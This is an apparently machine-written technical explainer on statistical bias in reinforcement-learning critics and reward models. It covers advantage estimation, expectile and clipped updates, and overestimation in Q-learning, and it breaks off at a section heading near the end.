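# Bias in Critics and Reward Models Trained on Noisy or Sparse Rewards

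## What critics and reward models estimate, and what counts as bias

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing, or a score for a finished piece of text. It often arrives long after the actions that earned it, and people often cannot judge every attempt themselves. Practitioners therefore train critics and reward models to provide estimates. A critic predicts the total future reward from a given situation. A reward model learns from human judgments and then scores behaviour in place of the humans.

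Critics and reward models both learn from feedback that can be noisy or sparse. Some of the error in their estimates is random and averages out. The rest may make the estimates too high or too low even on average, which statisticians call bias. Whether noisy or sparse rewards cause bias, and whether the update rule itself causes it, depends on the algorithm and what it estimates.

### States, returns and values

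In a simple example, a walker starts in the middle of a corridor three squares long and moves one square left or right each turn. Stepping off the right end gives a reward of 1, stepping off the left end gives no reward, and either exit ends the episode. Each square is a state, each step is an action, and the rule for choosing steps is the policy, which here is to toss a fair coin.

The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. The value function, V, gives the average return that follows each state under the policy. In the corridor, the values are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, which are the chances of leaving by the right-hand end. If the policy changes to "always step right", all three values become 1. Values depend on the policy as well as the state, so a critic's estimates have to change as the policy learns.

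Many algorithms also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. They multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, the value of the middle square drops from 0.5 to about 0.38, because the rewarded exit is at least two steps away and usually more. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), implementations for language models usually set γ to 1, which means no discounting.

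A critic starts from guesses and corrects them with experience. The basic update is

V := V + a(target − V)

where the step size a is the fraction of the error to correct at once, and the bracket is the prediction error. The choice of target matters a good deal. One can wait for the episode to end and use the full sampled return. Or one can use the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, r + γV(next), which is called bootstrapping.

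Suppose every estimate in the corridor is 0.5, a is 0.1, and the walker goes from the middle square to the right square and then out, collecting 1. With full returns, the estimates for both squares rise to 0.55. With bootstrapping, only the right square's estimate rises, because the middle square's target is the right square's current estimate of 0.5, so its prediction error is zero. On some later walk, the middle square's target will be 0.55 and its estimate will rise a little, so the effect of the reward spreads backwards one step at a time.

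Bootstrapping makes the targets less variable. Once the values are correct, a full return from the middle square is either 0 or 1, while a bootstrapped target is either 0.25 or 0.75, which has the same average but half the spread. However, bootstrapped targets depend on other estimates, so if the estimate for the right square is wrong, the error carries over into the estimate for the middle square.

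### How a critic helps to train a policy

In actor-critic methods the policy is the "actor", and the critic exists to help improve it. The useful quantity is the advantage: how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

From the middle of the corridor, a step to the right has a Q of 3/4 and so an advantage of +1/4, and a step to the left has an advantage of −1/4. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

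The algorithm has to estimate the advantages because their true values are unknown. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) describe the trade-off between bias and variance. Full returns give an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to change the policy, but its variance grows with the length of the episode because each action's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others. Using a critic reduces the variance but introduces some bias. They considered bias worse because more data averages out variance, while an algorithm with a biased estimate may fail to converge even with unlimited data, or may reach a poor policy that is not even a local optimum.

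Their method, generalized advantage estimation, makes the trade adjustable. It starts from the one-step prediction error,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ ranges from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, and the estimate uses the critic for all reward beyond the next step. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the full discounted return minus V(s_t).

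In the corridor, suppose the critic values the right square at 0.9 instead of 0.75 and the other squares correctly. With λ = 0, the estimated advantage of stepping right from the middle is then always 0.4 instead of 0.25, however many walks the algorithm observes. With λ = 1, the estimates still average 0.25. An error in the middle square's value does less harm because it shifts the estimated advantages of both actions by the same amount, and the shift cancels on average when the policy updates. Schulman and colleagues could therefore show that λ = 1 introduces no bias into the policy update however bad the critic is, though the individual advantage estimates may all be wrong. By contrast, if the real aim is undiscounted reward, a discount factor γ below 1 biases the update even with a perfect critic, and in their experiments the best λ was much lower than the best γ.

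All of this applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. In the usual arrangement, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the last token receives the score for the whole response, earlier tokens receive only small penalties for drifting from a reference model, and generalized advantage estimation spreads the credit backwards. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, with no penalties, a terminal reward R of 0 or 1, and γ and λ both equal to 1. The value of an unfinished response is then the probability that the finished one will succeed, and the estimated advantage of each token is R − V, where V is the critic's estimate of that probability before the token is written. If the critic gives an unfinished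 proof a 70 per cent chance, the next token's estimated advantage is 0.3 if the proof succeeds and −0.7 if it fails.

### Reward models

The score R may come from a checker, an automatic procedure such as an answer match or a unit test. For qualities that no such procedure can test, it usually comes from a reward model. The standard training data are comparisons: a judge, human or sometimes another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these choices into scores. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

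P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores mean an even chance that judges choose A. If A leads by 1, judges should choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model to minimise the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.13 for a pair ranked correctly by two points and 2.13 for a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin.

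The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no predicted preference. Because the judges compare responses to the same prompt, the comparisons also don't determine a separate offset for each prompt. A reward model trained this way therefore cannot meaningfully be called "too high" overall. Its bias is in the differences between scores, for instance when it consistently scores the worse response higher.

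A reward model and a critic can look almost identical in code because each is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number. The reward model scores a complete response, while the critic predicts future reward from an incomplete one. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that engineers normally freeze the reward model while the policy trains, to keep the objective fixed. The critic keeps learning because its target changes with the policy.

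In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured how far ordinary reward models are from value functions. He trained reward models from seven base models and tested how often they scored the better of two responses higher. They were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time on complete responses, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time on the first half of each response, which is mostly close to chance, because the training had not given scores at intermediate tokens any meaning. He then added two terms to the training loss. One pulls each intermediate score towards the final score, which has the same form as learning from full returns, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token, which has the same form as bootstrapping. Half-response accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent in the largest model, and one model could then serve as both reward model and value function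 during policy training. The difference between the two therefore depends more on training than on architecture.

In training from human feedback, the critic estimates the expected quality of the text "under the reward model and regularization terms", according to the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its bias should therefore be measured against the score that the policy will actually receive. A critic can predict that score perfectly even when the reward model's scores don't reflect what people want.

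### Noise, sparsity, variance and bias

Noise and sparsity are different properties of feedback. Feedback is noisy when the same behaviour in the same state earns different rewards on different occasions, because the world is random or because judges disagree. It is sparse when an informative reward seldom arrives. A slot machine that pays a random sum on every pull is noisy but not sparse. A reliable answer check on a mathematics problem is sparse but not noisy, since it gives one number for perhaps thousands of tokens but always the same number for the same response. Even this check is a noisy target for a prediction made partway through the response, because the remaining text could lead to a right or wrong answer.

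Variance and bias are properties of the estimate. Suppose a whole training run were repeated many times with fresh data, and the critic's prediction for the same state were recorded each time. The variance is the spread of those predictions. The estimation bias is their average minus the true value, so it is positive for overestimation and negative for underestimation.

Measuring a critic's error or bias requires the true value or something close to it. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studies the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm), approximates the true value by fixing an unfinished response, having the same policy complete it many times, and averaging the outcomes to get a Monte Carlo reference value. If the true chance of success is 0.7, a single completion gives 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of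 about 0.46, and averaging a hundred completions reduces that to about 0.05. The critic in these experiments is not trained on such averages, because its target at every token is the outcome of the single response the policy wrote. A gap between a prediction and the reference value shows an error, but only a pattern of gaps in the same direction shows bias.

### A coin-flip reward

Does noise in the target produce bias by itself? The smallest possible test has a single state and a reward that is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the true value is 0.5. Apply the basic update with a fixed step size a and the same weight for good and bad surprises. Taking averages on both sides gives, after n flips from a starting guess V₀,

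average of V_n = 0.5 + (1 − a)^n (V₀ − 0.5)

With a = 0.1 and a starting guess of 0, the average estimate is 0.33 after ten flips and 0.497 after fifty, so the bias dies out. Individual estimates keep fluctuating, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.11, because each flip still moves the estimate, for example from 0.5 to either 0.55 or 0.45. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.035 but makes learning correspondingly slower. A step size that shrinks as 1/n turns the rule into an ordinary running average, which settles on 0.5.

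When rewards are rare, the estimate can be unbiased and still be too low most of the time. If the coin gives a reward of 1 only once in a hundred flips on average, and a = 0.1 as before, the true value is 0.01. One large upward correction balances about ninety-nine tiny downward ones, so the estimate's long-run average is also 0.01 and its bias is zero. But each reward raises the estimate to at least 0.1, ten times the true value, and after about 22 misses in a row it falls below 0.01 and stays there until the next reward. At a randomly chosen moment the estimate is too low about four times out of five, so someone who inspected this critic only once would probably call it pessimistic.

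Noise alone does not bias an estimate, but several other things can. If the update rule weights positive and negative errors differently, the estimate settles at a quantity called an expectile instead of the mean. Selecting the largest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, ran an algorithm that does this at every update on a small grid with random rewards. Its estimate for the starting square was about 14.75, when the correct value was 0.36. Initial values also bias estimates, and because their effect fades only with updates, it may persist in states that the policy seldom visits. Limited fitting causes bias because a neural network shares its parameters among all states and cannot correct one without disturbing others; Li and colleagues found critics whose predictions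 stayed nearly flat along a response while the reference values jumped. If the labels behind the reward are faulty, an estimator may fit them exactly and still be wrong about what the judges were supposed to measure.

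## What an update rule converges to when gains and losses are weighted differently

The basic update gives good and bad surprises of the same size the same weight. Suppose instead that the step size is a₊ when the target X lies above the estimate and a₋ when it lies below:

V := V + a₊(X − V) if X ≥ V

V := V + a₋(X − V) if X < V

For now, X is a reward drawn from a fixed distribution. If a₋ is twice a₊, rewards below the estimate count double, and the estimate converges to a value below the mean. The size of the gap depends on how much the rewards vary.

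### Where the estimate settles

The estimate stops drifting at the value v where the average upward correction equals the average downward one. Write (z)⁺ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and E for an average over many draws. The condition is then

a₊ E[(X − v)⁺] = a₋ E[(v − X)⁺]

The two averages differ by E[X] − v, so with equal step sizes they balance only at the mean. With unequal step sizes, the solution is an expectile at level a₊/(a₊ + a₋). The mean is the expectile at level 1/2, and giving disappointments double weight produces the expectile at level 1/3. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from the econometricians Newey and Powell, whose 1987 results guarantee exactly one solution. The expectile also minimises a squared loss in which shortfalls count a₋/a₊ times as much as gains, so a neural network can learn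 it by ordinary gradient descent on that loss.

For a reward that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the condition becomes a₊p(1 − v) = a₋(1 − p)v, which gives

v = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p))

When a₋ is twice a₊, the estimated value of a fair coin converges to 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 instead of 0.5. The estimate for a reward that arrives one time in ten converges to 0.1/1.9 = 0.053 instead of 0.1.

The asymmetric rule multiplies the odds of reward by a₊/a₋. When this ratio is one half, even odds become 1 to 2, and odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18. For rare events the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the critic's estimate is close to half the true probability. At p = 0.9 the estimate is 0.818, only 9 per cent too low. The proportional bias is therefore largest for sparse rewards, although the absolute gap is largest for probabilities a little above one half.

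The bias disappears when the outcome is certain. The formula gives v = 1 when p = 1 and v = 0 when p = 0, whatever the step sizes. An estimate that starts too high or too low moves towards the constant reward, but faster from one side than the other. Doubling the spread of the rewards around their mean doubles the bias. For normally distributed rewards and a₋ = 2a₊, the estimate settles about 0.28 standard deviations below the mean.

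Halving both a₊ and a₋ makes the estimate steadier but doesn't change the value it converges to, because their ratio stays the same. More data only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value. The size of the error depends on how uncertain the outcome is, so the error can change the order of two options. A learner with these step sizes would value a certain reward of 0.4 at 0.4 and a fair coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1 at 0.333, so it would prefer the certain reward even though the coin flip has a mean of 0.5.

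### What the convergence theorems require

Bellini and colleagues prove that in the single-state case the estimate converges to the expectile with probability one, for any fixed ratio of a₋ to a₊. Their economics paper is about people who weigh an outcome more heavily when it falls short of what they expected. The proof requires bounded rewards drawn independently from one distribution, and shrinking step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/n. The infinite sum lets the estimate move any distance, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. With a fixed step size, only the estimate's long-run average converges, and for a reward of 0 or 1 that average is exactly v in the formula above.

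Sequential decisions are harder, because the target contains other estimates that are changing too. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, treat Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value Q(s, a) of each action and uses the highest estimate at the next state in its target. They pass the prediction error δ through a function u before applying it:

Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + a[u(δ) − x₀]

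Here x₀ is a reference level, usually 0. The two-step-size rule is the case where u is linear with a different slope on each side of zero. Shen and colleagues credit that case to Mihatsch and Neuneier, who in 2002 gave positive errors the weight 1 − κ and negative errors the weight 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. When κ is 1/3, negative errors count twice as much as positive ones.

The theorem assumes finitely many states, actions and random outcomes, a policy that keeps trying every action in every state, and step sizes that shrink as before. The function u must also be increasing, with a slope that stays between two positive constants. Then Q converges with probability one to the values at which the average of u(δ) equals x₀ for every state and action. These values are the expected returns only if u is a straight line and u(0) = x₀.

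Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) still requires bounded rewards but assumes less about u, so its proof also covers curves taken from psychology. In *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, Kose and Ruszczynski (2020) prove convergence for risk-averse critics that approximate values with a weighted sum of features instead of storing one number per state. None of these proofs covers a neural network with a fixed step size, which is what most people train.

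There is also disagreement about optimistic weights, which count good surprises more than bad ones. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when an expectile of level 1/2 or lower replaces the mean in the recursive equation for values, each round of updating shrinks the largest gap between two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. This is the usual way to prove convergence. The paper adds that the result fails at higher levels, where the weights are optimistic.

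That remark seems to be wrong when the values are stored in a table. At every level, an expectile never falls when the outcomes rise, and adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the expectile. So if two sets of estimates differ by at most d, their targets differ by at most γd, and so do the expectiles of those targets. The theorem of Shen and colleagues also allows both optimistic and pessimistic weights.

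### How the distortion builds up over several steps

When the targets are full returns, the rule distorts the distribution of outcomes once. Bootstrapping repeats the distortion at every step, because each target contains an estimate that is already too low.

Let disappointments count double in the corridor, where the true values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The target for the middle square is the value of the left square or that of the right square, with equal probability, so its estimate settles where

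V(middle) = [2V(left) + V(right)] / 3

The other two squares have similar equations, with 0 and 1 at the exits, and the solution is 0.067, 0.2 and 0.467. These bootstrapped values are the true values for a walker that steps left with probability 2/3. Learning from full returns with the same two step sizes gives 0.143, 0.333 and 0.6.

Bellini and colleagues show that a pessimistic expectile equals the mean under the worst distribution that can be reached by raising the odds of any event by at most a factor of a₋/a₊. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to sequences of decisions, where the expectile values are the values in the worst environment within certain limits. Someone who expects the real world to be less favorable than the training simulator may want these values, though they are still not the expected returns in the simulator.

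The build-up matters most when a reward depends on a long run of lucky steps. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only if five fair coin flips in a row succeed, so the true value at the start is 1/32. With full returns and double weight on disappointments, the estimate is 1/63, about half the true value. With one-step bootstrapping, each flip divides the value by three instead of two, and the estimate is 1/243, less than a seventh of the true value. Steps without randomness pass the estimate back unchanged, apart from the discount. The underestimate therefore depends on how many uncertain steps lie between a state and the reward, rather than on episode length alone.

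### Weights that change with the size of the error

The two-step-size rule jumps from one weight to the other at zero. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a weight that changes smoothly with the error:

V := V + 2a · σ(β(X − V)) · (X − V)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β sets the attitude to risk. With β = 0, the weight is always 1 and the rule is the ordinary update. With a negative β, large disappointments get a weight close to 2 and large pleasant surprises get a weight close to 0.

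When the targets follow a normal distribution, this rule settles at a quantity called the free energy,

F = (1/β) log E[e^(βX)] = mean + (β/2) × variance

The proof compares errors of the same size on either side of v. If v lies below the mean, an error of +δ is more probable than one of −δ, and for a normal distribution the ratio of their probabilities is e^(2δ(mean − v)/variance). The ratio of their weights is e^(βδ). At v = F the product of these ratios is 1 for every δ, so the upward corrections from errors of +δ and the downward corrections from errors of −δ cancel on average.

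The cancellation depends on the distribution being normal. Delétang and colleagues ran the rule on 4,000 samples from a standard normal distribution and 4,000 from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, ten times for each of five values of β. The estimates stabilised around the true free energies in the normal case. In the uniform case they settled at other values whenever β was not 0, although they still rose with β. The rule is also inaccurate for yes-or-no rewards, such as a fair coin with β = −2, where it settles near 0.22 but the free energy is 0.28.

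Delétang and colleagues motivate their rule by saying that no update from single samples estimates the free energy for an unknown distribution. The framework of Shen and colleagues does contain one, at least on paper:

V := V + (a/β)(e^(β(X − V)) − 1)

Setting the average correction to zero gives E[e^(β(X − v))] = 1, so v = F for any distribution of X. But the corrections can be impractically large. With β = −2, a target 5 below the estimate produces a correction of about 11,000 times the step size. The exponential also violates the slope condition of the convergence theorem, so Shen and colleagues have to truncate it.

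One advantage of the free energy over expectiles is that, without discounting, its effect does not build up along the path, because the free energy of the next state's free energy is the free energy of the final outcome. In the corridor with β = −2, the middle square gets 0.28 with both bootstrapping and full returns. With a discount factor below 1, the two no longer agree.

### Many biased learners and one distribution

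A single asymmetric learner does not converge to the mean, but a group of learners with different ratios of gain weight to loss weight can provide much more information about a reward than its mean. Comparing the values at which three learners settle for three rewards, each with a mean of 0.5, illustrates this.

| Reward | a₋ = 2a₊ | a₋ = a₊ | a₊ = 2a₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every time | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
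| 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 5 with probability 0.1 | 0.263 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

The learner with equal step sizes cannot distinguish the three cases. The gap between the optimist and the pessimist grows with the uncertainty, and in the last row the optimist is much further from the mean than the pessimist is.

With enough learners, the whole distribution follows. Let r be the ratio a₋/a₊ for one learner, v its estimate and m the mean, which the learner with r = 1 supplies. The balance condition rearranges to

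E[(v − X)⁺] = (m − v) / (r − 1)

Each learner gives one point on the curve that plots the reward's average shortfall below v against v. The slope of this curve at any v is the probability that the reward is at most v, so the full curve determines the reward distribution. A finite number of learners gives only some of its points, and filling in the rest requires assumptions.

If each learner bootstraps only from its own later estimates, it converges to the nested values from the corridor. The middle square then gets a value of 0.2 instead of 0.333, the expectile of the return, and the formula above recovers the wrong distribution. To recover the right one, the learners would have to use the whole group's estimates to reconstruct the distribution of later returns and draw their targets from it.

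Neuroscientists have proposed that dopamine cells form a group of this kind, and Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, tested whether the idea also works as an algorithm. He trained nine critics, from pessimistic to optimistic, and updated the policy with the median of their transformed errors. One version used the plain pair of step sizes, with ratios of up to 4 to 1. His own version, DROP, used the exponential rule above with nine values of β. He compared them on six tasks in which simulated robots learn to hop or run, with twelve random starts for each method.

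DROP matched or beat the alternatives on all six tasks. The plain version generally did poorly and scored worst on two tasks. Its prediction errors did not shrink, and the bias of its pessimistic critics kept getting more negative.

Kobayashi attributes the result to a discontinuity near zero error, although the corrections are continuous there and only their slope jumps. His comparison doesn't isolate that cause, and he had tuned the number of critics and the range of optimism for DROP. The experiment is a reason to distrust the plain rule inside a large neural-network system, but it provides little evidence about whether either set of critics had learned the correct distribution, which Kobayashi did not set out to prove.

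### Updates that use only the sign

An update can also ignore the size of the error altogether and move the estimate up by a₊ when the target is higher and down by a₋ when it is lower. The movements balance when

a₊ P(X > v) = a₋ P(X < v)

This describes a quantile, the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. The share is again a₊/(a₊ + a₋), so equal steps lead to the median. Bellini and colleagues point out that expectiles belong to a family of generalised quantiles, in which the balance condition uses the errors raised to some power. Power 1 gives expectiles, and power 0, which leaves only the sign, gives ordinary quantiles.

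Quantiles resist extreme values, so making the largest reward in the data a thousand times larger does not change the median. This is a serious drawback when rewards are sparse. If a reward of 1 arrives one time in ten, the median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the reward were a million. When the reward is always either 0 or 1, a sign-based learner settles at one of those two values, except when the probability of reward exactly balances its upward and downward steps. Even with equal step sizes, its estimate can be far from the mean.

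Quantile learners are therefore mostly useful in groups. Many learners at different quantile levels estimate the distribution directly, and the average of their estimates approximates the mean.

### Clipped errors and robust losses

A very common compromise between updating on only the sign of the error and updating on the full error is to use the error as it is up to a threshold τ and cut anything larger down to τ. This is gradient descent on the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) uses this loss for rewards whose extreme values would distort an ordinary average, and states that the size of the gradient is the smaller of |error| and τ.

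The rule treats positive and negative errors identically. Yet take τ = 1 and a reward of 10 that arrives one time in ten, with 0 otherwise. The mean is 1. Near the resting point, every success produces an error of almost 10, which the rule cuts to 1, while every failure produces a small error of v that passes unchanged. The balance is

0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × v

so v is about 0.11, a ninth of the true value. A reward of 1,000 would give the same 0.11. If the rare event is a loss of 10 instead, the estimate is −0.11 and the critic is far too optimistic. The direction of the bias depends on which tail of the distribution is longer, and nothing in the formula of the update gives it away.

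A smoother loss gives almost the same result. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the squared loss in the critic's equation with τ²(√(1 + (error/τ)²) − 1), which changes gradually from quadratic to linear instead of switching at τ. With τ = 1 and the same reward, the balance point is again about 0.11. Raising the threshold reduces the bias. With hard clipping, the estimate is 0.56 at τ = 5 and exactly 1, the true mean, from τ = 9 upwards, because errors measured from the true mean are then never large enough to clip.

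Symmetric rewards avoid the bias, but the estimate may not settle on a single value. If the reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability and τ is 1, the upward and downward corrections are both 1 for any estimate between 1 and 9, so they cancel on average and the estimate wanders within that range. The slope condition in the theorem of Shen and colleagues rules out this case, because a clipped error has a slope of zero beyond the threshold.

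In *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, Patterson, Liao and White (2022) distinguish two ways of using the Huber function. One applies it to each sampled error and then averages the results. The other averages the errors in each state first and applies the function to that average. Most deep reinforcement learning code uses the first, so the clipping acts on the noise in individual rewards, with the consequences just described. Patterson and colleagues note that this update, combined with bootstrapping, does not minimise any known loss, and that where it converges in general is an open question.

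If the average is taken before the Huber function is applied, the noise in individual rewards cancels first. In a table with one entry per state, the solution is then the true expected return. The Huber function matters only when the critic cannot fit every state, for example when it cannot distinguish two states and must give them the same value. The Huber loss then spreads weight more evenly across states than the squared loss, which gives the most weight to the states with the largest errors.

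Patterson and colleagues compared the squared and robust losses on small problems. On one where a rarely visited state shares its features with a frequently visited one, the squared loss gave a solution about twenty times worse than the robust loss did. On two ordinary random walks, the squared loss was slightly better. The robust loss requires a more complicated algorithm because one sampled error is not enough to estimate the gradient, so a second learned function must track the average error in each state.

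Clipping single errors may still be worth the bias it causes, because very large corrections can wreck a neural network. Clipping first became popular because it made learning more stable in some games, but according to Patterson and colleagues, tests on a wider range of problems have not consistently confirmed that benefit. If a checker gives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end, with no discounting and estimates between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, so clipping at 1 has no effect. The bias is a danger in tasks where rewards are rare and on a larger scale.

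### Asymmetry on purpose

Some algorithms deliberately weight positive and negative errors differently so that their estimates do not converge to the mean. Hysteretic Q-learning does this for teams of learners that share a reward but cannot see each other's choices. Each learner makes large updates when outcomes are better than expected and small ones when they are worse.

Suppose two robots each choose between lifting a table, which earns a reward of 1 if both lift and 0 if only one does, and sweeping, which always earns 0.4. Early in training, each robot's partner chooses at random and lifts 30 per cent of the time. A learner that weights gains and losses equally values lifting at 0.3, below the 0.4 for sweeping, so both robots learn to sweep. If the weight on gains, a₊, is ten times the weight on losses, a₋, the learner values lifting at 3/3.7 = 0.81, so both robots keep trying to lift.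 Once both always lift, the reward is always 1, so the bias disappears and the estimate converges to the correct value of 1.

The method works here because the failures come from a partner who will improve. If lifting instead fails 70 per cent of the time because the table is slippery, the rewards look the same and the estimate is again 0.81, but it is now wrong, and the robots keep choosing an action worth 0.3 over one worth 0.4. Hysteretic Q-learning estimates an upper expectile of the return given the partners' current behaviour, which is close to the best case when a₋ is very small. The method suits tasks where most of the noise comes from teammates, but it does harm when the environment is the main source.

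Implicit Q-learning avoids part of this problem by using the unequal weights in only one of its two steps. It learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It first fits V(s) to an upper expectile of the estimates Q(s, a) over the recorded actions in that state, because the highest estimate among all possible actions would depend on guesses about unrecorded ones. Then it fits Q(s, a) to r + γV(next) with equal weights for positive and negative errors.

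If a fifth of the recorded actions in some state have a Q of 1 and the rest have a Q of 0, the average is 0.2. The expectile at level 0.9, where a₊ is nine times a₋, is 0.69. Raising the level brings the expectile closer to 1, the value of the best recorded action. So V estimates something between the average value of the recorded actions and the value of the best ones, and a policy trained on V can do better than the average demonstrator.

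The second step keeps luck out of the estimate by weighting gains and losses equally. Suppose a state has one recorded action, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin toss. Q settles at 0.5, and so does V, because there is only one action. A single asymmetric update applied directly to the reward, also at level 0.9, would settle at 0.9, overstating the action's value because of lucky tosses. However, how well the two steps separate luck from the action's value depends on the accuracy of the Q estimates. When data are scarce, some estimates are too high by chance, and an upper expectile gives those more weight, which is a milder form of the bias that comes from taking a maximum.

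## Overestimation from taking the maximum, and when Q-learning converges anyway

Q-learning gives good and bad surprises equal weight, yet its estimates are often too high, because the targets it learns from are too high. Suppose a learner takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′. Q-learning then makes the update

Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

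The step size is now written α because a stands for an action, and max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest estimate among the actions available in s′. Q-learning aims to learn the values of the best possible policy, which would choose the best action in s′. That action is unknown, so the update uses the one with the highest estimate. An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate happens to be large and positive.

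### Why the highest estimate is too high on average

The proof takes two lines. Whatever the errors are, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action b. That remains true after averaging over many training runs, and it holds for every b, including the one with the highest average. Therefore

E[max_b Q(s′, b)] ≥ max_b E[Q(s′, b)]

If each estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action, so the left-hand side is either correct or too high. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2016) note in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that the two sides are equal only if the estimates already identify the best action with certainty. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

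The size of the excess depends on the noise and on the number of actions. Take two actions with the same true value and independent, normally distributed errors X and Y with standard deviation s. The larger error is

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the second term averages s/√π, or 0.56s. For ten actions the integral has no similarly simple form, but numerical integration gives 1.54s. For a hundred actions it gives 2.51s, so the excess grows slowly with the number of actions.

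Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the case in which the errors are spread evenly between −e and e. With n equally good actions, the maximum is too high by

e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

and the target by γ times that. The excess in the maximum is a third of e for two actions and 0.82e for ten, and it can never exceed e because no single error does. Their errors came from the imperfect fit of a neural network or similar approximator rather than from random rewards, so the result applies even in a world without any randomness.

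The excess shrinks quickly when one action is clearly better. With two actions and normal errors, it falls from 0.56s to 0.20s if the true values differ by s, and to less than 0.01s if they differ by 3s. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the worst overestimation in navigation, where many moves lead to places of about equal merit, and less in board games, where few moves are good. However, Fox and colleagues point out that noise harms the policy most when the difference between two actions is about as large as the noise, because noise seldom hides a large difference and confusing two nearly equal actions loses little value.

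Sparse rewards make the proportional error large. Suppose each of ten actions has a 1 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0, so its true value is 0.01. The learner tries each action ten times and averages the results. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the hundred tries gives a reward, and a single success in ten tries gives an average of 0.1. The expected value of the highest average is about 0.068, nearly seven times the true value.

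### How bootstrapping multiplies the excess

An excess in one target becomes part of an estimate, which then appears in the targets of earlier states. Suppose the maximum adds a new excess of size d to the target at every step of a long path. The estimate at the start of the path contains its own excess, a discounted copy of the next one, and so on:

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, the total is at most ten times the excess of a single step, and with γ = 0.99 it is at most a hundred times. An estimate approaches these limits only if the path is long and the same excess recurs at every step. Over 20 steps at γ = 0.99, the total is about 18 times the single-step excess.

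If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the learner would still choose the right actions, but Thrun and Schwartz showed that the build-up can reverse the order of the estimates. Suppose a robot earns 1 for entering a goal, with γ = 0.95. The action that enters the goal is worth 1, the action before that is worth 0.95, and values keep falling with distance, so the robot can find the goal by moving toward higher values. If each state has five equally good actions and the estimates have errors of up to 0.1, the maximum is too high by 0.067. The estimate one step back from the last action is then 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.013, and the one before that is 1.026. The estimates now rise with distance from the goal, so they no longer lead the robot toward it.

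If c is the excess in the maximum, this reversal happens whenever γ is above 1/(1 + c), which is 0.9375 in the example. The calculation assumes the largest possible excess at every step, so it gives the point above which the reversal becomes possible. In one version of their robot simulation, though, Thrun and Schwartz often saw estimates that were too high by 10 or more, when no correct value could exceed 1.

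### Why a table of values still converges

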